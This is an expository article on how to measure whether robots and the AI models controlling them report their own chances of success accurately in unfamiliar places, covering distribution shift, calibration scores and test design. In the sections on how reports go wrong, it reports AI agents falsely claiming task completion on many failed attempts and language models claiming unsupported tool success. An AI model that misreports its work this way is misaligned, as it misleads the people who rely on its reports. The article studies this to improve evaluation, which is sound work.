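# Whether AI systems report their own capability correctly in unfamiliar physical environments

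## What a robot says about its own ability, and why a new place can make it wrong

A self-report is any statement or number that a robot, or an AI model controlling one, gives about its own ability to do a task. It can be a probability of success, a sentence such as "I can't reach that shelf", or a signal that the task is finished. People use self-reports to decide whether to give the robot a task, when to step in, and whether to check the result. Developers can test self-reports in their own laboratory, but whether the reports stay accurate in a building the robot has never entered is a separate and harder question.

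Suppose someone asks a household robot to carry a glass of water from the kitchen to a table at the end of a hallway, over a floor the robot has never crossed. Before moving, the robot can predict its chance of arriving without a spill, say 90%. Halfway along, after a wheel slips, it can update that estimate. At the table, it can claim completion by reporting that the glass is in place. All three reports belong to one attempt, meaning one run of a task from start to success or failure.

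### Before, during and after the task

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) draws the same division and describes a small humanoid robot with a version of each report built in. To make the prediction, the robot stores each action's starting conditions, the conditions that must hold throughout, the expected effects, and a probability of success that it updates after every attempt. For a task with no stored probability, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A basic action with no history gets 0.5. For example, if grasping and setting down the glass each have a record of 0.95, and crossing the hallway counts as one untried action, the prediction is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 45%. The 0.5 is a placeholder, so the prediction would be the same whether the hallway floor was carpet or ice.

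A robot's prediction of its own performance can also become outdated during a task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found fewer task failures when the robot gave its human partner a confidence estimate beforehand, and participants took more control when that estimate was low. The tasks were short and simple. On longer ones, according to the same paper, the estimate goes out of date and can lead a person to push the robot past its limits. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes comparing what the robot observes with what it predicted, and recomputing the confidence when the two diverge.

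A claim that a task is complete differs from a prediction because it describes the present and is either true or false. If a robot predicts a 90% chance of success and then spills a glass, that one failure does not refute the prediction. An evaluator has to judge predictions over many attempts by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the success rate.

### Training and distribution shift

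Many robots now learn their skills from recordings of people steering them through a task, or from practice in simulation. Engineers adjust the model until its outputs fit these examples. What the model learns holds for conditions like those in the examples. If the robot then meets different conditions, the difference is called a distribution shift.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, use a delivery drone to distinguish two forms of distribution shift. If the drone's vision model learned from daytime pictures and the drone now flies at night, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), has changed, but the relation between an input *x* and its right answer *y*, p(*y* | *x*), has not. If the drone's motors have slowly degraded, the same command in the same situation produces a different motion, so p(*y* | *x*) has changed and the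 learned relation is out of date. Sinha and colleagues also note that image classifiers often assign high probability to wrong answers on unfamiliar data, so a model's confidence can become unreliable along with its answers.

Moving from simulation to a physical robot is another shift in environment, and the resulting difference in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine general-purpose AI models on physical robot arms, lists some of the causes: arms sag, calibration drifts, and cameras at different angles give slightly different positions for the same object.

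### What a camera can reveal

An unfamiliar environment is a physical setting that differs from the training and calibration conditions in ways that can affect success. For the robot with the glass, the differences might be these:

| What differs | Example | What a camera can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dim light, patterned tiles | Nearly all of it |
| Objects | A taller, heavier glass | Shape and size, but not weight or balance |
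| Layout | A chair in the hallway | Most of it, unless something blocks the view or is transparent |
| Ground and friction | Floor polish, a film of water | Weak clues from gloss and texture |
| Sensors | A camera knocked a few degrees off | Sometimes, if a known landmark is in view |
| The robot's own wear | A stiff joint, a smooth tyre | Little until the robot moves |

Hidden physical properties can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five learned controllers in simulation on 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The controllers succeeded in 83% to 94% of attempts with nothing changed, and in 77% to 93% with new looks and layouts but ordinary physics. When the simulator also varied 13 physical attributes, including mass, balance, friction and joint damping, success fell to between 32% and 44%, although an automatic planner had confirmed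 that every task was still possible. Not all of that drop comes from hidden properties, since the 13 attributes include table height and small camera displacements. The two higher ranges also come from published results, not the team's own runs.

Visible changes can lower a robot's success rate. *H-VLA*, a 2026 paper on physical robots, tested π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. With 50 demonstrations per task, π0 had an average success rate of 83% in familiar conditions, 31% with objects in new positions and 44% with new scenes or objects. The paper's own model fell less, from 93% to 83% and 66% respectively. In simulation, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) found that changes made before the task began lowered the success rates of 17 controllers by 25 to 42 percentage points each. Some controllers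 went through the original grasping motion even after the researchers had removed the object. Five controllers that succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under either of two changes alone succeeded in only 9% to 13% under both. A robot that passes separate tests for each kind of unfamiliarity may therefore still fail in a real building, where several kinds occur together.

It is hard to judge from a camera image how slippery the ground is. *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots* (2024) points out that people judge slipperiness from gloss and roughness, often imprecisely. *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies* (2023) observes that rain can turn a grassy field to mud without changing how it looks, and a vision model may be unable to learn a property that leaves no visible trace. *Slip Detection and Surface Prediction Through Bio-Inspired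 Tactile Feedback* (2023) cites a warning in Boston Dynamics' user guide that a change of surface can make the company's robot fall. Touching the ground helps a robot judge it. *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) describes a legged robot's controller that estimates friction from the history of its body sensors once the robot steps onto a slippery platform.

Suppose the robot delivers the glass in 90% of attempts on dry floors and 40% on wet ones, and its training covered only dry floors. In the new building, half the floors are wet, and the robot's camera can't tell which. The robot still predicts a 90% chance of success, but its actual success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. The 25-point gap is overconfidence, meaning that the robot's average stated confidence is higher than its actual success rate. Lowering every prediction to 65% would correct the average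 but wouldn't help in choosing which hallway to avoid.

Suppose the robot then rolls a few metres, and that it slips early on 80% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. If it slips, the chance that the floor is wet is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, and the estimate of success drops to about 46%. If it doesn't slip, the chance of a wet floor is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, and the estimate rises to about 81%. After moving, the robot can therefore give different estimates for floors that got the same estimate before.

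### The controllers, and what they can do in late 2026

VLAs are one of the two main kinds of learned controller. They usually need extra training for each new job, and they normally output movements without any statement about success. The other kind is a frontier language model, a leading general-purpose model that wasn't built for robots but can control one through tool calls or code. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model writes target positions for the arm and gripper as text, processes the new camera images, and writes the next command. Because it already produces language, it can also produce a self-report. In Leet and colleagues' set-up, the model had three possible actions: move, declare the task done, or give up with an explanation.

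Physical success rates are middling for both kinds and vary widely. *LM-X* (2026) compared three VLAs on seven physical tasks after task-specific training. Their mean success rates were 73.5%, 50.7% and 36.4%, with the paper's own model scoring highest. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that a robot from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded 52% of the time on a set of household chores after training on each one. It also reports that a pharmacy-warehouse robot needed new training for every item added to the shelves.

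Among the nine language models that Leet and colleagues ran on physical arms, the five better ones stacked a set of bowls in at least 70% of attempts. In 180 attempts at standing bottles upright, the nine models got one bottle standing in 6 and two bottles in none. The bottles lay near the limit of the arms' reach, which made the task unusually hard, and a cap of 40 actions per attempt lowered scores on the other tasks. The best average score over six tasks, with credit for partial progress, was 48.4%. The paper also summarises other physical tests, which had mixed results. In one, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached at least 80% in seven of eight set-ups. Another team stopped after 33 attempts because the same model kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

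These figures depend more on the choice of tasks than on anything else. Du and colleagues compiled results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 98% on two simulated test suites to 7% on physical desk tasks. Scores also vary widely within simulation. In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed 85.8% of 500 tasks new to it. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) found that no frontier model completed any of 25 tasks drawn from paid work such as welding, and that the best model reached 32% on an easier set. Scores are also rising quickly. Leet and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 54 days to the record scores between July and October 2026, so by the time someone reads a test of one model's self-reports, that model may no longer be in use.

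Older field robots work differently. Engineers give the robot an explicit map of its surroundings and a motion model, which is a set of equations that predicts how it will move for a given command. A planner then searches for a route that the equations allow. Some newer robots keep parts of this design. The legged robot in *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (2021) bumped into a wall its cameras had missed, registered the collision through its body sensors, and added the obstacle to its map. A prediction from a map and a motion model can be just as wrong as one from a learned controller, but its assumptions are written down, so an engineer can look up the friction value and measure the floor to check it.

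### How a report goes wrong

Sometimes a system's sensors don't give it enough information to tell whether it has succeeded. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra put a lid on 6 mm off-centre and tilted by 5.6°, outside the tolerances of 2 mm and 4°. The camera view looked almost the same as after a correct placement. Leet and colleagues found a similar problem with the bowls, whose walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on air. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl. Weaker models often misread the gripper and let go of bowls they already held.

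A language model can also lack information about the other parts of the robot system. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose at each step whether to act itself or hand control to a VLA. It handed over most of the work, including work the VLA did unreliably, and success in simulation fell from 90% to 58%. Wu and colleagues suggest that showing the model the VLA's past successes and failures might fix this.

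In other cases the system has the information but does not use it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents as robot controllers and found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh model, shown only the final images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. How many true successes the model accepts also matters, because a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Du and colleagues describe the same fault in the middle of a task. In 9.5% of grasp failures, the model went on lifting or carrying an object that had already left the gripper.

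A system can also report something its evidence doesn't support. The clearest evidence of this comes from software tools rather than robots. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) showed six language models the output of a tool that had failed and asked them to report to the user. Across 3,600 responses, the models claimed a success they had no evidence for 22.8% of the time under ordinary instructions and 0.8% under a strict rule tying each claim to evidence. The models saw the failed output in both cases, so it is hard to tell from their responses whether the rule made them more candid or made them read the output more carefully. With a robot, it will often be just as hard to tell whether it misreported what it knew or failed to use the information it had.

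The causes are still worth separating because fixing one does little to fix another. Stricter reporting rules cannot supply a friction measurement, and a better camera does not help an agent that ignores the images it already has. *CodeActionBench* (2026) also notes that an attempt can reach its budget limit before the agent gives any verdict, and argues for counting these cases separately from wrong verdicts.

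"Can I trust what the robot reports?" is therefore too vague to test. An evaluator would have to specify whether the question concerns the prediction in the kitchen, the estimate after the slip or the claim at the table. The evaluator would also have to specify the task, since a record with empty plastic cups is weak evidence about a full glass, and the physical conditions, including the place, the floor and the state of the wheels. The decision that depends on the answer matters too, because it determines how reliable the robot needs to be. A 90% chance of arriving without a spill may be enough if someone can mop up, but far too low if the glass holds acid.

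## How to score a robot's confidence against its results

Once an evaluator has settled which report, task and conditions to test, the evidence is a list of attempts. Each attempt supplies two numbers: the confidence *c* that the robot gave, between 0 and 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define perfect calibration as

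P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, for every *c* between 0 and 1,

where *C* and *Y* are the confidence and outcome of an attempt picked at random. Among attempts with a confidence of 80%, 80% succeed, and the same holds at every other level. A robot can meet this condition and still be of little use, so evaluators also measure discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank attempts that succeed above attempts that fail.

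Two imaginary robots show the difference. Each attempts 100 deliveries in its home environment and completes 70. Robot A states 70% confidence before every attempt. Robot B states 90% confidence before 60 attempts, of which 54 succeed, and 40% before the other 40, of which 16 succeed.

### Four scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate. The evaluator sorts the *N* attempts into bins of similar confidence and computes

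ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × | success rate in bin *m* − mean confidence in bin *m* |,

where *n*ₘ is the number of attempts in bin *m*. Both robots score 0, which is perfect. Robot A's single level matches its success rate, and so do both of Robot B's, since 54 of 60 is 90% and 16 of 40 is 40%. ECE therefore rewards honest averages and ignores whether the reports separate good attempts from bad ones. In simulated tests by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, a constant forecast like Robot A's even had a lower ECE than the trained methods.

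Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a third robot reports 60% confidence on 50 attempts, of which 40 succeed, and 80% on another 50, of which 30 succeed. It succeeds more often when it is less confident. Yet a single bin from 50% to 100% has a mean confidence of 70% and a success rate of 70%, so ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.20. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors inside a bin cancel out.

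The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)².

A lower score is better. Robot A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and Robot B scores 0.15. If an attempt's true chance of success is *p*, the expected score for reporting *c* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². This is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so a robot can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its chance of success. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

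Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains how to split such a score into three parts: reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the Brier score, reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the success rate at that level, so 0 is best. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, which depends on the task rather than the robot's reports. Robot B's score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15, and Robot A's is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21.

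Because of the uncertainty term, a low Brier score may only mean that the task was easy. Zollo and Zemel tested two VLAs, UniVLA and OpenVLA, on one set of simulated tasks. UniVLA had the worse ECE (0.162 against 0.088) but the better Brier score (0.064 against 0.150), because 97.2% of its attempts succeeded, against 82.8% of OpenVLA's. It is therefore useful to compare each model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast at its actual success rate, which would be 0.027 for UniVLA and 0.142 for OpenVLA. Neither model's confidence beat the constant forecast, and UniVLA's did worse by a wider margin.

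Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is also a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y* ln *c* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *c*) ].

If a robot reports 90% confidence and then fails, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the NLL penalty is 2.30. At 99.9%, the penalties are just under 1 and 6.9, and at 100% the NLL penalty is infinite. NLL's heavy penalty suits tasks where a confident failure is dangerous, but Lane points out that one attempt can then dominate the average, which is a serious problem if some recorded outcomes are wrong. The two scores can differ widely, as one of Huang and colleagues' simulated results shows. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, and its confidence estimates had a Brier score of 0.034 and an NLL of 0.94. A constant forecast of 96.6% would have had almost the same Brier score, 0.033, but an NLL of only 0.15. Near-certainty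 on almost every attempt, including the 3.4% that failed, would produce this pattern.

The fourth score, AUROC, measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to define it. Pick one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random. AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

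AUROC = P(*C*success > *C*failure) + ½ P(*C*success = *C*failure).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Robot B's 70 successes and 30 failures make 2,100 pairs. In 1,296 of them (54 × 24), the success had 90% confidence and the failure had 40%. Another 708 are ties, and in the last 96 the failure had the higher confidence. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. Robot A's pairs are all ties, so it scores 0.50. The backwards robot scores 0.38.

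AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, not their values. If Robot B had reported 9% and 4% instead of 90% and 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.79. A single trial can also change the score a lot when one outcome is rare. With 48 successes and 2 failures, each failure determines half the score, so moving one failure from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.5.

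### The same two robots in a new place

Now both robots move to an unfamiliar building, where each completes only 40 of 100 deliveries. Robot A still gives every delivery a 70% chance of success. Robot B still gives 60 deliveries a 90% chance and the other 40 a 40% chance, but only 30 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 succeed.

| | A at home | B at home | A in the new place | B in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
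| Mean confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| NLL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The robots now have equally bad ECE and Brier scores, and Robot B has a worse NLL because it reported 90% confidence before 30 failures. Robot B is no longer calibrated, but its reports still partly discriminate between successes and failures, which Robot A's don't. A delivery Robot B rates at 90% is twice as likely to succeed as one it rates at 40%. Suppose a supervisor has time to watch 40 of the 100 deliveries. At home, watching the ones Robot B rated at 40% would cover 24 of the 30 failures, compared with 12 on average for a random choice. In the new building, it would cover 30 of the 60 failures, compared with 24 on average for a random choice.

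If the evaluator learns the new success rates and changes Robot B's 90% to 50% and its 40% to 25%, ECE returns to 0 and the Brier score falls to 0.225. Robot A can score 0.24 at best, by giving 40% every time. Robot B's advantage over a constant forecast was 0.06 at home and is now 0.015. Changing the percentages can't restore the lost 0.045, and it requires outcomes from the new building.

The ranking may not hold in a new building. Suppose Robot B gives low confidence to dim hallways. If the new building has carpet in its dim hallways and slippery polish in its bright ones, Robot B's AUROC could drop below 0.5. Only attempts in the new building can show whether the ranking holds.

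### How many attempts a claim needs

Huang and colleagues' physical robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts. The observed success rate is 96%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%. At a true rate of 86%, the robot would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding 48 or more times, and at 99.5%, it would have about the same chance of succeeding 48 or fewer times. So 50 attempts are too few to show whether the robot should report 90% or 99% confidence.

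A robot that succeeds in every test may still have a substantial failure rate. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the true success rate. After *n* attempts without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure when the true failure rate is *f*, to 5% and solving for *f*. A claim of "at most 1% failure" therefore takes about 300 failure-free attempts (299 by the exact formula). If one attempt fails, the requirement rises to 473 attempts.

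Success rates in the middle of the range take fewer attempts to estimate, but still more than most laboratories run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty near a 50% success rate at about ±30 percentage points for 10 attempts and ±10 for 100. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 gave a number of attempts. Among the physical tests with a count for each condition, the most common count was 10. Comparing two success rates takes even more attempts. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 attempts for each. That figure was for comparing two controllers, but it also applies to checking whether one robot's success rate has dropped by ten points in a new building.

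Sorting attempts into confidence bins multiplies the number needed, because each bin needs its own success rate. With 100 attempts spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 10 attempts and an uncertainty of up to ±30 points. Narrowing that to ±10 takes about 1,000 attempts, and testing five environments separately takes 5,000, or more than 80 hours at one attempt a minute. If a robot rarely gives a low confidence, the low bins fill more slowly. Zollo and Zemel ran 500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks and divided them into 12 equal bins of about 42, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly ±15 points for success rates near 50%. They estimate that the same study on physical robots would take thousands of runs.

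Too little data also biases ECE upwards, because chance gaps between confidence and success rate count as errors in either direction. A perfectly calibrated robot with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 would average an ECE of about 0.10 over 100 attempts in ten bins, and about 0.03 over 1,000. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model got a worse ECE than a mediocre one when there was little data. So an ECE of 0.10 from a small physical test is weak evidence that a robot is miscalibrated.

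Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that when a system can report any value in a range, no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assuming something about how the success rate varies with confidence. They propose a different measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the attempts by confidence, multiplies each attempt's error (*y* − *c*) by the next one's, and averages the products. For a calibrated system, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so the products average zero. The measure's accuracy guarantee needs no assumptions, but it is loose for the size of a robot test. With 100 attempts, the estimate could be off by up to 0.31, on a squared scale where a uniform 30-point gap scores only 0.09. It is simpler to have the robot report a few fixed confidence levels, as Robot B does, and to collect about 100 attempts at each.

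All these counts rely on attempts being independent. But if a gripper works loose at noon, every attempt that afternoon has the same fault. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulation of industrial work in which each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends treating a whole run, not a single job, as the unit of evidence.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes tests that can need fewer attempts because they stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient and give credit for partial progress. Abuelsamen cites a case in which graded scores needed 18 attempts to establish a difference that took 80 with pass-or-fail scoring. This reduction applies to comparing controllers. But if the robot reports a probability of complete success, partial credit doesn't directly show whether that probability was right.

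### What a pooled score can hide

Suppose a robot reports 80% confidence before every attempt and makes 100 attempts in each of five buildings. It succeeds 88 times in each of four buildings and 48 times in the fifth. That is 400 successes in 500 attempts, or exactly 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0 even though the robot is overconfident by 32 points in the fifth building.

Pooling can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Huang and colleagues scored their method on three physical tasks, and a constant forecast at each task's own success rate gives a comparison:

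| Task | Successes | Brier score of the method | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Towel folding | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| All attempts together | 115 of 151 | 0.158 | 0.182 |

Over all 151 attempts, the method beats a constant forecast of 76%, but within each task it does slightly worse than a constant forecast. Its overall advantage could come entirely from giving higher confidence to easier tasks, which a person could also do with a list of past success rates. The margins are small, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the method because the constants are based on the test results themselves. But there is no sign in these physical results that the confidence scores identified which individual attempts would fail.

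The number of environments limits a claim as much as the number of attempts does. For claims about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen recommends counting objects instead of attempts, and estimates that 93 objects are needed for a result accurate to ten points. The same applies to buildings. If a robot's reports prove reliable in ten buildings picked at random, they could still be unreliable in up to 26% of similar buildings, according to the exact version of the rule of three, and more attempts in the same ten would not change that figure.

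### Running the test

The evaluator should write down the success criterion before the first attempt. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of the three present counted this as a failure and the third as a success. The criterion they recommend lists each part of the job, including that the cup must end up on the table without tipping. For the glass of water, the evaluator would have to specify how many drops make a spill. The evaluator should also decide how to count an attempt that runs out of time or that a person stops.

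The written plan should also list the environments, the number of attempts in each, and the scores and bins to be used, so that an evaluator can't later drop an awkward building or pick the bins that give the lowest ECE. It should fix the starting conditions too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues line up each new scene with a stored image of the old one. This let them notice that a shirt-folding controller, which had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, failed all 8 from the same starting positions after someone reorganised the laboratory, which may have unintentionally made it an unfamiliar environment.

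Software should log each report with a time stamp before anyone knows the outcome. The test plan has to state which report counts. Zollo and Zemel mainly score the one before the first movement, since an average taken later may include estimates made after the robot has failed. Huang and colleagues score some reports halfway through the attempt, but for successful attempts they locate the halfway point from the moment of success, which nobody in the field could know in advance. A field test should use a point that the robot can identify at the time, such as ten seconds after the start or the moment the gripper closes.

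Where it is safe, the robot should also make attempts when it reports low confidence. If staff cancel every delivery with a reported confidence below 50%, the record contains no outcomes for those reports, and no one can tell whether the low confidence was justified. Setting a threshold for stopping, which comes later, also requires the outcomes of low-confidence attempts.

Someone other than the robot has to judge success. Abuelsamen notes that the error of one well-known system for turning objects in the hand was measured when the system's own controller predicted that it had reached the goal, which partly makes the controller the judge of its own attempt. Kress-Gazit and colleagues separate the person who writes the success criterion from the person who applies it, and keep the judge unaware of which controller is running. Toyota Research Institute's LBM team followed a similar blind procedure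 in about 1,800 physical attempts (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025). For self-reports, the judge should also not see the robot's confidence, because a report of 95% could lead them to count a borderline attempt as a success.

The evaluator should report results separately for each environment, as counts with intervals, before any pooled figure. The Toyota team did this for normal and altered conditions, with 50 attempts per task, controller and condition. The evaluator should also state whether anyone used outcomes from the new environment to adjust the confidence. Huang and colleagues made this adjustment for each set of altered simulated tasks before scoring the remaining attempts, so their scores on those tasks describe a robot that already had some results from the new conditions. For Robot B in the new building, the essential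 record is 30 successes in 60 attempts at 90% stated confidence and 10 in 40 at 40%. A reader can recalculate all four scores from these counts.

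## Getting a confidence estimate from a robot control model

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't normally output an estimate of whether the robot will complete its task. Developers train them to reproduce the movements that human operators made in recorded demonstrations. If a VLA outputs probabilities, they refer to the next movement rather than the whole task. To score a robot's confidence, an evaluator therefore has to build an estimate of success from something the model already computes.

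### What an action probability measures

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, controls seven quantities at each step: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins, called action tokens, and gives each bin a probability. The robot executes the most probable bin for each quantity.

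Training raises the probability of the bins that the operators chose, so a probability of 95% means roughly that the move is the usual next one. The usual move can still be part of a failure. For example, lifting the arm may be the usual next move even when the gripper has just closed without grasping anything.

A model can also assign a low probability to an action in an attempt that succeeds. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give the example of an arm that is moving with nothing in its gripper. If operators opened and closed the gripper at random during such movements, a model that copied them perfectly would have high uncertainty about the gripper action, even though that action doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that examples of correct actions aren't enough to predict success, and that the estimate has to be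 fitted to attempts with known outcomes.

The probabilities a VLA gives its chosen actions may still be related to its chance of success. Zollo and Zemel argue that both tend to be higher in familiar situations, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test.

### Averaging the probabilities

Their baseline takes the probability of the chosen token for each of the *D* quantities and averages them:

*c* = (1/*D*) Σ maxₖ *p*ₖ⁽ᵈ⁾,

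where *p*ₖ⁽ᵈ⁾ is the probability of bin *k* for quantity *d*. If the seven probabilities are 0.99, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the confidence is 82%.

Zollo and Zemel tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four suites of tasks, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the suites, which makes 22 combinations of model and suite. Each suite had ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, for a total of 500 attempts. The models had extra training on the suites beforehand, so the conditions were mostly familiar.

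ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The highest was OpenVLA's on the suite of long tasks, where it succeeded in 53.2% of attempts. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have a lower ECE on suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. NORA succeeded in 96% of attempts on one suite and still had an ECE of 0.210. Since it rarely failed there, nearly all of that error was underconfidence.

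The Brier scores are more discouraging. The constant forecast that beat two of these models in the earlier comparison would have scored better than the model's confidence in all 22 combinations. The raw confidence values may still be useful for ranking attempts.

Other ways of combining the probabilities worked better for some models. Taking the lowest probability instead of the mean reduced MolmoAct's average ECE from 0.116 to 0.083, and taking the highest reduced UniVLA's from 0.123 to 0.049. Each of these rules did badly on other models, so an evaluator would need task outcomes to choose a rule.

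Zollo and Zemel also tried a prompt ensemble. A language model writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction, such as "grasp the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The VLA computes a confidence for each one, and the average is the final confidence. The robot executes only the movements for the original wording. OpenVLA's ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on one suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on another and from 0.151 to 0.116 on a third. ECE changed by less than 0.01 for each of the other three models, which were tested on one suite.

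The ensemble averages out the model's considerable sensitivity to wording. Depending on the suite, only 10% to 43% of rephrasings produced exactly the same first arm movement as the original instruction. But moving the robot to a new building doesn't change the instruction's wording, so there is little reason to expect this method to detect a slippery floor there. The method is also slow. Huang and colleagues measured about 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for the plain average.

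### Correcting the numbers with known outcomes

Recalibration means fitting a correction from raw confidence to observed success rates. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers, α and β, and replaces each confidence *c* with

*g*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*c* + β)).

Fitting finds the α and β that minimise negative log-likelihood on attempts with known outcomes. When α is positive, the correction keeps attempts in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC.

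Temperature scaling fits a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Histogram binning groups attempts by confidence and replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between confidence and success, but it needs enough attempts in every bin. Platt binning fits a Platt curve and then averages its output within bins.

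For VLAs, Zollo and Zemel propose action-wise Platt scaling, which fits a separate α and β for each of the seven quantities and then averages the corrected values. They reason that some movements are much more common in the demonstrations than others. Nearly all demonstrations include opening or closing the gripper, while turning the wrist is rarer. They found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between quantities. They fitted each correction on 100 attempts and tested it on the other 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The action-wise version had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, in some cases by almost 20%.

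A correction is only valid in conditions like those it was fitted in. For Robot B from the earlier example, Platt scaling on the home attempts gives α = 5.2 and β = −2.5, which leaves its reports of 90% and 40% unchanged. In the new building, the correct values are α = 2.2 and β = −2.0.

### Confidence over the course of an attempt

Zollo and Zemel also tracked OpenVLA's confidence through each attempt on three suites. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts tended to be widest near the middle.

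The early improvement makes sense because the camera shows more as the arm approaches the object. The later decline occurs because the probabilities measure the model's certainty about its next movement, not its chance of completing the task. Once a robot has knocked over a bottle that it can't recover, its chance of success is zero, but its next movement may be as predictable as ever, so a supervisor could still see 95% at the end of the attempt.

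Averaging over the whole attempt causes a different problem, which Tang and colleagues call the "averaging trap". They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many bins. A failed attempt can have low entropy except for a short spike when something goes wrong, and the average hides the spike. On LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA's mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Using the highest average over any 70 consecutive steps raised it to 0.699. It rose to 0.838 when they also gave more weight to steps where the commands reversed direction, and tuned the window and the weights of the seven quantities on attempts with known outcomes. Settings tuned on a different suite reached 0.715, but that suite used the same simulator and robot.

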